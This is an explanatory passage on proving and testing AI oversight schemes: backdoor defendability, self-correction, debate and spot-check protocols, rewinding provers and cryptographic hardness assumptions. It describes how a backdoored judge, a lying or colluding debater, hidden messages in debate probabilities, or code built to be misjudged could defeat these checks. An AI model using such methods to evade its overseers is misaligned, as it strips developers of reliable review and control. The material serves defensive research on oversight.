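If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. In the proof, the honest circuit is an obfuscated program whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The attacker's circuit uses a damaged key that gives the right output everywhere except at the trigger, where a wrong output is hard-coded. Obfuscation hides this change. A defender given the trigger could notice the wrong output only by knowing the right one, and the damaged key contains no information about the right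 output, so no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing.

This is a stronger negative result than the earlier ones about undetectable backdoors, because the defender has both the model and the triggered input. An AI judge of ordinary size is also a polynomial-size circuit, so no efficient defence works for every possible judge. But a defence could work for a narrower class that contains the judges people train.

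Decision trees are one such narrower class. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can count the tests and reject any input that needs too many.

To see why, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^-60. A leaf that comes after 30 or more questions receives at most one input in 2^30, so all such leaves together receive fewer than one input in a million. A random trigger therefore almost certainly reaches a leaf of the honest tree after fewer than 30 questions. Let a and b be the number of questions on the trigger's path in the honest and backdoored trees. The two trees give different outputs on the trigger, so they also differ on every other input that follows the same two paths, which is at least a fraction 2^-(a+b) of all inputs. This fraction can be at most 2^-60, so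 a + b is at least 60. Since a is almost certainly less than 30, b is almost certainly more than 30.

The defender needs only one run of the tree and no other examples, so defence here is much faster than any learning algorithm could be. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function reached its answer rather than comparing that answer with others. Such defences may transfer better to deceptive alignment, since they don't rely on training a replacement.

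Finding mechanistic defences for richer classes is difficult. Thomas Read found a logical formula that defeats one natural defence, which is to flag an input if it gives some gate an unusual combination of values. His formula differs from a very simple honest formula on only one input, yet on random inputs every gate receives each combination of values at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula before checking it might expose the input where the two differ.

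A more general question is whether any natural class of functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues give artificial examples, such as a collection of random functions in which any two differ on about half of all inputs. Defence is trivial there because the attacker has no function that rarely differs from the honest one. One natural candidate is the class of polynomial-size circuits with logarithmic depth, which is not efficiently learnable if a certain problem about cube roots in modular arithmetic is hard. AISI calls finding a natural example a central theoretical challenge, and its agenda still listed the problem as open in December 2025.

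### Correcting a model's answers

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reversed the roles of chance and the attacker, so that nature determines the task and the attacker can choose any input as the trigger. The attacker also supplies the model. The defence runs the model on other inputs and computes the answer from its outputs.

Suppose the correct answers follow f(x) = 7x₁ + 3x₂, with all arithmetic modulo 101, so that numbers wrap around after 100. A company has a model f̃ that is right on 99% of inputs, but the attacker chose the other 1%. They include x = (2, 5), where the right answer is 29 and the model answers 0. The defender draws a random input r, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts:

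f̃(x + r) − f̃(r) = f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x)

The first equality holds if both of the model's answers are right, and the second holds because f is linear. With r = (60, 90), the defender asks about (62, 95) and (60, 90), and the model correctly answers 12 and 84. Subtracting gives −72, which is 29 modulo 101.

The attacker had to choose which inputs the model would get wrong before the defender drew r. Since r is uniformly random, x + r is too, whatever x is. Each query has a 1% chance of hitting a wrong answer, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the defender repeats this 21 times with fresh random inputs and takes the majority, the chance of a wrong final answer is below 1 in 10^13. The defender doesn't need to look inside the model or know whether it has a backdoor.

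Computer scientists developed this technique, called self-correction, in the 1980s to get reliable answers from faulty programs. Because f has only two coefficients, the company could just as easily learn f itself from a few examples. The technique is more useful for larger inputs, because learning a linear function of n real numbers takes a number of examples proportional to n, while the method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues needs no labelled examples and its number of queries does not grow with n.

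The method is more complicated for real numbers, because inputs usually come from a bounded region and x + r may fall outside it. Even inside the region, the position of x + r depends on x, so the attacker could put wrong answers where x + r is likely to land. The defender instead picks two random points on a straight line through x, so that each point by itself is uniformly distributed over the region. Extending the line through the model's two answers gives an estimate of the answer at x, and taking the median of many estimates removes the effect of outliers.

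Extending the line also magnifies small errors by a factor proportional to n. To guarantee an answer within δ of the ideal one, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For inputs of 100 numbers and a tolerance of 1, this means an error of at most 0.0005. For polynomials of degree d, the same idea works with d + 1 points, but the errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d.

### What the true function has to look like

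Self-correction does not require the defender to trust the model. The defender must know that the model is accurate on average, but can check this with a modest number of labelled examples. The security guarantee assumes that the correct answers are close to a function with suitable structure, such as a linear function or a low-degree polynomial.

For yes-or-no inputs, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can also produce an entire clean model if a few strong patterns describe the correct answers. This is true of shallow decision trees and of functions that depend on only a few parts of the input. If the depth or the number of relevant parts is about log n, cleaning takes polynomial time, while the standard algorithm for learning from scratch takes about n^(log n) steps.

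The security definition requires the cleaned model to be essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. The attacker's choice has almost no influence on the result, so no part of the backdoor can remain. The guarantee is weaker in the versions for real numbers, because the attacker may still be able to move an answer within the permitted error.

They also proved that no such method can work for every task. If the correct answers have no structure, knowing the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to any other, so querying the suspect model is no better than collecting the same number of labelled examples. Some checks in an oversight scheme have the right structure, including the matrix products in Freivalds' test. But nobody knows how to use verdicts on random code changes to calculate whether a given change is safe, and adding a random change to a dangerous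 one usually produces code that doesn't run.

Some older defences need less structure but are easier for an attacker to defeat. In their work on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues offered a way to "immunize" a model when it is used. Christiano and colleagues explain that this method assumes the model is smooth, and that it resembles randomised smoothing, which queries the model on slight variations of the input and combines the answers. A malicious trainer can defeat smoothing by corrupting the model's answers on all inputs close to the trigger, which barely affects its overall accuracy. Self-correction spreads its queries over all possible inputs, so the trainer would have to corrupt the answers on a large share of them, which would ruin the model's accuracy.

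### When mitigation is possible and detection is not

In the linear example, a defender who corrects the answer can also detect the attack, because the corrected answer of 29 differs from the model's answer of 0. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, asked whether having one of these abilities always means having the other. They assume an honest trainer, so the attacker cannot plant a backdoor and can only choose difficult inputs after training. A defence by detection must flag every input the model gets wrong, while a defence by mitigation may instead supply its own correct answer.

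For classification tasks, where each input has one correct answer, they proved that a defence by detection exists if and only if a defence by mitigation does. A defender with a detector can return the model's answer on every input the detector does not flag. A defender who can mitigate can flag every input on which the mitigated answer differs from the model's. The two answers cannot both be correct, and the mitigated one is reliable, so a difference indicates that the model's answer is wrong.

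This comparison fails for generative tasks, which have many valid answers. Two programmers may fix the same bug correctly with different code, so different answers are not a sign of error. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming several advanced cryptographic tools exist.

The inputs in this task have difficulty levels, and a valid answer to an input at level k is itself an input at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K examples can only handle levels up to about K. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it until it fails, which takes around 200 calls if K = 10,000. Encryption hides an input's level, so a detector cannot tell the hard input from an ordinary one, even with far more examples than the model had in training. A defender can mitigate the attack without knowing the level. With about √K fresh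 examples, roughly a hundred in this example, the defender can raise an input by the required amount without decrypting it.

A 2026 revision of the paper, retitled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proves that every learnable classification task has either a working defence or a "transferable attack" once the stronger side's computational resources are about the square of the weaker side's. A transferable attack produces inputs that look ordinary and fool every defender up to a certain size.

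The revision also gives a simple transferable attack. Each ordinary input contains a public key, a bit and an encryption of that bit, and the correct answer is the encrypted bit. A model can learn this task by copying the visible bit. The attacker then submits inputs in which the visible bit is random and independent of the encrypted one. Every efficient defender gets about half of these wrong and cannot distinguish them from ordinary inputs, so neither detection nor mitigation works.

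For generative tasks, the revision describes a case with neither a transferable attack nor a defence fixed in advance. A defender who starts computing after the input arrives can still succeed with about the square root of the training budget. This supports using more computation when a model is used. But the defence in the proof runs a separate computation instead of the trained model, so it doesn't show that letting a model reason for longer would have the same effect.

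### Describing a bad input without producing it

Relaxed adversarial training also avoids searching for a trigger, by reasoning about the model itself. The tester describes a set of dangerous inputs, such as all inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048, without having to produce one. An overseer then estimates how likely such an input is in deployment and how likely the model is to misbehave on it. Evan Hubinger's version penalises the model by the product of these two probabilities. If the overseer expects a matching input once in a million uses and thinks the model would misbehave on 90% of them, the estimated risk is 9 in 10 million per use.

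The description has to be informative, because a description like "inputs on which this model misbehaves" fits every trigger but the overseer still has to estimate how common such inputs are. To judge a useful description without an example, the overseer also has to understand how the model would process a matching input, so the proposal depends on good interpretability tools.

Relaxed adversarial training helps when a tester can recognise a trigger condition but cannot produce an input that satisfies it. It does not help when the tester cannot recognise the condition, as with a white-box undetectable backdoor. A tester that could efficiently and correctly describe such a backdoor's trigger could also tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones, which the hardness assumptions rule out.

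*Eliciting bad contexts* asks for an actual input instead of a description. Testers can confirm such an input by running the model on it, so the post suggests the problem may be easier than eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can reliably check the report.

A solution would let testers search for inputs that make an AI monitor overlook an attack. In debate, they could look for strong counterarguments that the debaters had learned to avoid. Even if each search took a lot of computation, developers could run it occasionally and use the results to train classifiers that need less computation.

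The post suggests using the model's internals to guide the search. A tester could first find an internal state that leads to bad behaviour, then look for inputs that produce this state. But these inputs may look nothing like the original context. *ContextBench*, a 2026 benchmark for methods that modify a model's context, found that leading methods struggled to trigger a chosen behaviour while keeping the text fluent. Its two improvements to an existing search method gave a better balance between triggering the behaviour and fluency.

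A commenter on *Eliciting bad contexts* objected that nearly every language model trivially has bad contexts. According to the commenter, someone who controls the numbers that represent a single token can dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. A useful definition therefore has to exclude jailbreaks, and nobody in the discussion had a complete one. One reply suggested asking whether the model would start to misbehave on its own, on inputs that no adversary had chosen.

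### Explaining why a model never fails

Testers could also look for a reason why a model behaves well on every input, instead of searching for inputs where it misbehaves. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, conjectures that such reasons exist in a precise sense. It builds on mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

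The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which transform a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits without losing information. Let P(C) be the property that circuit C never turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every circuit C with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
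- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

A random circuit is extremely unlikely to have the property. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit maps each of them to an output ending in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024. About 1,024 of them should therefore produce such an output, and the chance that none does is roughly e^-1024, or 10^-445. For general n, the estimate is e^(-2^n). Some circuits with a simple structure do have the property, such as one that flips every bit and so turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that a short string can describe.

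Sampling cannot establish the property for large n. A random circuit has about 2^n inputs that violate the property, but a randomly chosen input ending in n zeros violates it with probability only 2^-n. For n = 128, a red team would almost certainly find no violation by sampling, even though the circuit has about 10^38 of them.

If the 99% in the conjecture were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. The 99% requirement lets V accept some circuits that lack the property. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has the property with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. V may have to accept such a circuit based on this structure, without establishing whether the property holds.

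The Alignment Research Center wants explanations of this kind for neural networks, in a form that computers can use even if people cannot understand it. A full explanation of a model's good behaviour in training could help to estimate the probability of rare failures and to flag inputs on which the model behaves well or badly for a different reason. If the conjecture proved false, the centre might lose confidence in such explanations and change its research direction.

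Even if the conjecture is true, it does not give developers a safety test. Suitable advice would exist, but there may be no efficient way to find it. The guarantee against wrong acceptances covers only random circuits, and a circuit with a planted backdoor is not random, so an attacker could try to build one that V accepts even though it violates the property.

*Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, a later post, proves that a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones, given an extra assumption about how one circuit problem can be converted into another. A commenter on the post saw no reason why that assumption should hold. In another discussion, Hilton said that the conjecture would have to be abandoned if random circuits had property P more often than expected, because the property would then be no great coincidence.

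In December 2025, AISI's agenda listed proving the conjecture as an open problem. Neyman suspects that the conjecture can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics, so a proof may be impossible even if it is true. He still thinks it is realistic to find a specific verifier that probably works.

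## Oversight protocols whose soundness is proved

A soundness theorem gives an upper bound on an oversight scheme's error for every strategy in a stated class, whereas red-teaming can only give a lower bound. The theorem guarantees the upper bound only if its assumptions hold, so a developer who relies on it has to test those assumptions instead of searching for cheats.

Suppose the company with the 80,000-line code change has a review procedure that it trusts but lacks the resources to run. The company would split the change into 4,000 pieces of 20 lines, ask an engineer whether each piece could do harm, and approve the change only if every answer is no. The AI claims that this procedure would end in approval. The company wants to check this claim by asking the engineer far fewer than 4,000 questions.

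### Human judgement as an oracle

Theorists model the engineer as an oracle, a function that anyone can query without seeing how it works. The AI has learned to predict the engineer's answers, and the verifier can ask the engineer a few questions directly. An oracle can also stand for a database, a laboratory test or the web. A theorem about interactive proofs relativises if it still holds when prover and verifier can both query an oracle, whatever the oracle answers.

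Some of the most famous theorems in the field do not relativise. One is IP = PSPACE, which shows that a single untrusted prover can convince an efficient verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. Its proof turns the statement into equations between polynomials, for instance by replacing "x and y" with the product xy. The verifier then tests the equations at random points, where x might be 17 instead of 0 or 1. A formula still has a value at such a point, but an engineer cannot answer a question whose text has been replaced with arbitrary numbers.

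Chen and colleagues quote AISI's alignment team, which holds that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This requirement matters less for claims that can be stated completely in mathematics, such as those in Philipp's machine-checked proofs, because checking them requires no human judgement.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no protocol can save the verifier work on every computation that uses an oracle. For any running time t, there are computations of t steps for which the verifier must make as many oracle queries as the computation itself, up to a constant factor. This holds even if the prover and verifier can exchange many messages and the protocol only has to be sound against efficient provers.

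The intuition, as Chen and colleagues explain it, is that if the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. In the company's review, a dishonest AI can report 3,999 answers correctly and lie about the one harmful piece. A verifier that checks 100 of the 4,000 pieces at random misses the lie 97.5% of the time.

The proof uses an oracle that gives random answers (the "ROM" in the title stands for random oracle model), so knowing all the other answers does not help to predict the missing one. An engineer's answers to similar questions are related, and a protocol could in principle exploit this. But its designers would need a mathematical description of that relationship, which nobody has for human judgement. Protocol designers have instead added assumptions about the provers, the computation or the oracle.

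### Debate with a fully written-out argument

One such assumption is that the AI faces an honest opponent. If a second AI knows which piece of code is harmful, it can name that piece, and the verifier needs to ask the engineer only one question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved a general version of this. The first debater writes out every step of a computation, including its prediction of each oracle answer. The second debater accepts the result or points to one step, and the verifier checks only that step.

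For a computation of T steps, each debater needs on the order of T log T steps, and the number of questions put to the human does not grow with T. An honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge has to read very little. The debate is about a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other names a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. In a circuit with 2^30 (about a billion) gates, the name takes 30 bits. The judge reads the name and the first debater's values for that gate and its two inputs, 33 bits in all. The judge cannot read much less, because any verdict that depends on all n bits of an input requires reading at least about log₂ n bits.

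A debater that must write out every step cannot make an obfuscated argument. The debater that called RSA-2048 prime could not simply assert that an interval contains no factor. It would have to write out all of the trial divisions, about 10^308.

This also limits the protocol, because the theorem covers only claims that a person with enough time could have verified by reading the whole argument. If an AI can tell that a design is dangerous but cannot set out its reasons step by step, the theorem does not apply. Prover-estimator debate tries to remove the need for the full written argument. Honest debaters must also predict human judgement accurately on every question, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras concede that this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

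Real engineers may answer the same question differently on different days. The version of the protocol for uncertain judgement allows for this. The first debater states a probability for each answer, and the two debaters jointly draw a random number to choose the answer, so neither controls the outcome. If the second debater objects to a probability, the verifier collects human judgements and compares them with the stated probability.

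The protocol needs the same number of judgements for all computations of a given stability, but with the published constants that number is about 20 million, even for a very stable computation. A tighter analysis might reduce this, but the verifier has to detect discrepancies of 1 in 600, and measuring a probability near one half that precisely takes hundreds of thousands of judgements.

The number also grows with the square of a factor K, which measures how much small changes in the oracle's probabilities can add up in the final result. For the company's review, K is at least 980, because if each piece's chance of passing falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that all 4,000 pass falls to about 2%. Asking the engineer about every piece would therefore take far less work than the debate.

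Chen and colleagues object mainly to the assumption that one debater is honest. Both debaters also need equal abilities and a proper incentive to oppose each other. After training, the debate runs without human feedback, and the developer trusts the first debater's output unless the second objects. If the second debater had learned to stay silent, the developer would trust every output.

### One prover and spot checks

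Chen and colleagues remove the opponent and restrict the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If the AI claims a false result for such a computation and lists the answers that supposedly lead to it, more than a fraction ε of those answers must be wrong. A verifier that checks q of them at random therefore misses all the wrong ones with probability at most (1 − ε)^q. For ε = 1% and 200 checks, this is about 13%, and more checks make it as small as desired.

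Spot checks work only if the AI fixes its list of answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. In the computationally sound protocol for robust computations, the AI first sends a hash of the list, as in Kilian's design, and proves that the listed answers lead to the claimed result. The statistically sound protocols replace the hash with checksums and a series of interactive proofs.

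When questions depend on earlier answers, one early lie can change everything the AI has to ask later. Chen and colleagues therefore count an answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the question the AI actually reached.

Their four protocols involve different trade-offs. In the table, n is the length of the input, ℓ the number of questions to the oracle, D the length of the longest chain of steps, and d the number of levels of questions that depend on each other. The entries omit constants, most logarithmic factors and the extra work needed to reduce the error further.

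| Soundness | Condition | Oracle queries | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | ε-robust, and no question depends on earlier answers | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D |
| Statistical | ε-robust | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Computational | ε-robust | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
| Computational | The oracle is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | n | log n |

Statistical soundness requires a lot of computation because of the term εℓD. With a million questions, D = 100 and ε = 1%, this term equals a million, so the verifier's computer does about as many steps as there are questions. The human still answers only a small share of the questions, and human time is usually scarcer than computer time.

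The last protocol needs only one query because two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. The AI encodes its questions and answers as two polynomials, and checking them at one random point will almost certainly reveal a wrong answer. This requires an oracle that can be queried at such points, which is possible for a suitably converted database but not for a human engineer.

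Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on a few of their answers means little. They suggest that developers could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

The company's review shows the limits of this suggestion. One harmful piece among 4,000 is enough to make the change unsafe, so a single wrong answer can turn a rejection into an approval. Suppose the company puts each question to 101 engineers and takes the majority answer. A cheating AI then has to falsify 51 answers instead of one, but those 51 are only about 1 in 8,000 of the 404,000 answers. Catching the lie with 95% probability would take roughly 24,000 spot checks, six times the number of questions needed to ask one engineer about every piece.

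Redundancy helps only if one flaw affects a large share of the answers. A flaw might do so when the questions are about how the whole program behaves, but not when they are about separate pieces.

### Rewinding the prover

A hash stops an AI from changing its list only as long as the hash function is secure. Guan and colleagues do without one by using the fact that the verifier controls the computer the AI runs on. The verifier can save the AI's complete state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask something else. The AI then has no memory of the first question. A protocol that uses this ability is a rewindable interactive proof. In outline, theirs works as follows:

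1. The AI carries out the computation and encodes a full record of it with an error-correcting code, so that any two valid records differ in many places.
2. The verifier saves the AI's state.
3. The verifier asks for the contents of one place in the encoded record, restores the saved state, and repeats this for other places.
4. From the replies, it checks that the record leads to the claimed result.
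5. It picks some of the recorded oracle questions at random, puts them to the real oracle and compares the answers.

The AI answers every question about the record from the same saved state, so each answer can depend only on the place the verifier asks about. A cheating AI therefore does no better than one that wrote down its whole record in advance.

For a robust computation, one run accepts a false result with probability at most 1/3, and 26 runs bring this below 2^-40. The bound covers every prover whose replies depend only on the restored state and the new message, including provers with unlimited computation. In the notation of soundness error, this class contains all of D if the rewinding works, so the bound also covers strategies that are in D but not in R. After reading the circuit once, the verifier runs in time that depends on the input and output lengths and on 1/ε, but hardly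 at all on the size of the computation.

Guan and colleagues tested the resources required on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that receives only six pixels of an image and is correct about 59% of the time. Each circuit queried the oracle on many random six-pixel views of one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. The number of views ranged from 2^8 (256) to 2^26 (about 67 million).

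The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, almost regardless of circuit size, because the median robustness ε stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. The implementation required (1 − ε)^q to be at most 2^-41, which takes q = 77 checks at ε = 0.31, but would take about 2,800 at ε = 0.01 and about 28,000 at ε = 0.001.

On the largest circuits, the verifier took about an eighth as long as evaluating the circuit directly, and the prover took about 60 times as long. Guan and colleagues also converted an existing hash-based proof system to rewinding, which made its prover about twice as fast. Part of the speedup came from a lower security level. A prover that works alone needs a higher level because it can retry in private until it gets easy questions, whereas a rewound prover gets only one attempt per run, which the verifier sees.

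The experiment measured how much work a proved guarantee takes, not how often real oversight tasks satisfy its conditions. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images whose smallest circuits were at least 1/8 robust, and they point out that a verifier could have estimated such a majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and their circuits did neither.

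Rewinding does not help with the company's review, which is not robust. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) removes the need for both robustness and an honest opponent by having the oracle digitally sign each answer. The AI can then prove that it used only genuine answers, and the verifier does not have to query the oracle again. But the engineer still has to answer all 4,000 questions and sign each answer, so the method saves work only for the verifier. It suits oracles that can answer with little effort, such as a database running on trusted hardware.

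### A trusted protocol that accepted false statements

The verifiers in these protocols question the prover live. Proof systems on blockchains usually work like Micali's certificates, where instead of answering a live verifier's questions, the prover derives the questions from a hash of its own messages. This method is called the Fiat–Shamir transformation, and its usual security proof treats the hash function as a random oracle.

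Green discussed an attack that Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) published in *How to Prove False Statements*. It works on a standard protocol that was widely studied and used in practice. For every possible hash function, they constructed a computation and a proof that makes the verifier accept a false result for that computation. Earlier examples of such failures had all involved protocols designed to fail.

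The attack relies on a difference between a random oracle and the hash function that replaces it. Nobody can look inside a random oracle, but a hash function is a short program that the computation being verified can also run. An attacker who chooses the computation can therefore design it around the questions the hash function will produce.

Khovratovich and colleagues extended the attack to any circuit and any desired output. The attacker rewrites the circuit without changing what it computes, then gets the verifier to accept a proof that it gives the desired output. Any security guarantee would therefore have to depend on how a circuit is written and not just on what it computes.

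Like Green, Bruce Schneier considers the attack highly contrived, and he writes in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* that he does not expect it to lead to practical attacks. This is less reassuring for oversight, where the AI may write both the program and the proof and could make the program as contrived as the attack requires.

The failure came from replacing the verifier's coin tosses with a hash function. The theorem was correct, but it covered only the original, interactive protocol. Researchers found the problem by examining an assumption in the security proof. A red team that attacked the finished system with ordinary programs would probably never have found it.

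### Which assumptions a red team can test

Searching for cheats that a theorem already rules out is mostly wasted effort, except to find mistakes in the software, since the running code may differ from the protocol in the proof. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras checked their theorem about uncertain judgement with the proof assistant Lean, but the checked version has different constants and a different source of randomness. They advise trusting the checked constants when in doubt.

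Red teams are well placed to test for outside memory, which would void the rewinding guarantee. They can give the AI a random 20-bit number, restore its earlier state and ask for the number. Without outside memory, the AI will be right about once in a million attempts. The team can repeat this while the AI has access to each tool, log, cache and network connection it will have in deployment. The test may still miss unusual channels, such as slight delays caused by earlier activity on shared hardware. The saved state must also include the AI's source of random numbers.

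In debate, the red team can plant known errors in written-out arguments and count how many the second debater reports. It can also reward the two debaters for working together to get a false claim accepted. If they learn to do this, the developer should not assume that one of them will stay honest.

Robustness is harder to test. Guan and colleagues could calculate it exactly because their circuits took a simple majority. For most other computations, a tester would have to change some of the answers and see whether the result changes. Changing answers at random is a poor test because robustness is defined by the worst choice of answers to change. In the company's review, a tester who changes 40 of the 4,000 answers at random has only a 1% chance of changing the decisive one, and will usually conclude that the review is robust.

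The tester therefore has to search for the few answers that matter most, which may be computationally hard. A successful search disproves robustness, but the procedure may not be robust even if the search fails. For critical tasks, it is safer to design the procedure so that its robustness can be proved by calculation, as it can for a majority vote.

No soundness theorem shows that the oracle is right. If engineers regularly overlook a certain kind of flaw, an honest AI will prove that their review of code with that flaw ends in approval, and the protocol will correctly accept the proof. A robust protocol tolerates a small share of mistaken answers, but an AI that writes the code also decides what the engineers are asked about, and it could fill the change with code they tend to misjudge.

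A red team can usefully look for such code, since it knows which of its submissions are harmful, but its results again give only a lower bound on the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open whether debate can tolerate an oracle that is wrong on some questions. Chen and colleagues raise a more basic problem. The verifier must at least be able to describe the computation to be done, so their protocols do not cover tasks that people cannot specify.

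A correct verdict can also have side effects. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied the debate protocol for uncertain judgement, in which the verifier tolerates small deviations in the stated probabilities. A debater can use these deviations to convey information unrelated to the question without noticeably reducing its chance of winning, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose an extra check for deviations that persist over several rounds, which limits this particular strategy. A red team can test for the effect by training a debater both to win and to pass on a hidden message.

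For computationally sound protocols, the developer also has to trust a hardness assumption, such as the difficulty of finding collisions in a hash function. A red team's failed attempts to break the assumption add almost no evidence that it holds, because cryptographers have already attacked the standard functions for years with far larger budgets.

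## How far the hardness assumptions still hold

Cryptographers trust a hardness assumption mainly because capable people have tried for years to break it and failed. In 2026, AI systems found several attacks that those people had missed. Most of these are asymptotic, meaning they beat older methods once the input is large enough, perhaps far larger than any input in use. Only a practical attack, one that works on the sizes people use, can expose a cheat that somebody has already planted, but an asymptotic attack may force future planters to use larger keys.

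### Why nobody has proved hardness

Proving a problem hard means ruling out every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to prove that every circuit for the problem is large. A circuit with on the order of T log T gates can simulate any program that runs for T steps, so if every circuit for a problem is large, every program for it is slow. The paper's own bounds concern constant-depth circuits, which are much more limited than ordinary programs. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP.

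Cryptographers can more easily prove links between problems than prove how hard those problems are. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that, for many public-key schemes, an efficient attack would give an efficient way to solve a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains open. The remaining evidence for its hardness is a record of failed attacks, which, like any red-team result, covers only what somebody tried.

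### If one-way functions did not exist

If an efficient algorithm could reverse every easily computed function on most random inputs, most planted cheats would be easy to find. For example, a signature scheme generates its public and private keys from random bits. A tester who found the public key in a judge's weights could use the algorithm to find random bits that produce it, then generate a working private key from them.

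The white-box backdoors would fail too. Without one-way functions, an efficient test can distinguish any two distributions that are easy to sample and clearly different, such as the weights of honest and backdoored models. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would stay undetectable, because its honest and backdoored weights have nearly the same distribution. But anyone could find colliding inputs without the key, so having the key would give little advantage.

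Two kinds of cheat could survive if one-way functions did not exist. A random 128-bit string would stay hidden from a red team that can only submit evidence, because finding it would take too many submissions, however fast the team could compute. Obfuscated arguments might also survive. Without one-way functions, nobody could efficiently generate hard problems together with their solutions, but it might still be possible to generate hard problems alone. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo named this possibility Pessiland in 1995. A dishonest debater needs only the problem, while someone planting a backdoor also needs the solution, which serves as the key. The argument that RSA-2048 is prime would no longer work, because factoring would be easy, but other obfuscated arguments might.

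If one-way functions did not exist, honest verifiers would also lose the protection of Kilian's protocol and its successors. These protocols rely on collision-resistant hash functions, which cannot exist without one-way functions, so an efficient prover could cheat. Statistically sound protocols would be unaffected.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was a stronger and more specific conjecture than P ≠ NP. It concerned 3-SAT, a problem that sets conditions on n yes-or-no variables, with at most three variables in each condition, and asks whether some choice of values meets them all. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions an algorithm from 1985 that needs only about 1.618^n, which for 100 variables reduces about 10^30 steps to 8 × 10^20. ETH stated that such improvements have a limit:

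There is a constant c > 0 such that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn) × L^(O(1)), where L is the length of the formula.

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this in October 2026. In a simplified version of OpenAI's proof, Shiva Kintali gives, for every ε > 0, an algorithm that solves a formula with m conditions in at most

C_ε × (n + m + 1)^(c_ε) × 2^(εn)

operations, where C_ε and c_ε are constants that depend on ε. So the base of the exponential can be as close to 1 as one likes. A separate algorithm for each ε is enough, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out, because ETH claimed a single constant that holds against every algorithm.

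In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. In a statement on AI use, quoted in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026), they say they used OpenAI's Astra extensively to explore constructions and formalise proof sketches, and that the main ideas are their own.

None of this shows that P = NP, which would require a polynomial-time algorithm. ETH implies P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP could still be true if ETH is false. An algorithm can violate ETH and still be much slower than polynomial time. For example, a running time of 2^(n/√log₂ n) violates ETH, yet for a million variables it is still about 2^224,000.

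The refutation doesn't give a practical attack either. The constants C_ε and c_ε may be enormous for small ε. Turning a cipher into a 3-SAT formula also adds many variables for intermediate results. Suppose the formula for a cipher with a 128-bit key has 10,000 variables. An algorithm with running time 2^(n/√log₂ n) would take about 2^2,700 steps, while trying every key takes 2^128.

The refutation leads to larger speedups for some problems than for others. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists independent set, the problem of finding a large group of vertices with no links between them, among those that now have subexponential algorithms. An algorithm is subexponential if its running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0. Cliques can also be found in subexponential time, because a clique is an independent set in the graph that links exactly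 the pairs of vertices not linked in the original. But this doesn't help with planted cliques, because exhaustive search for them already takes only n^(O(log n)) steps.

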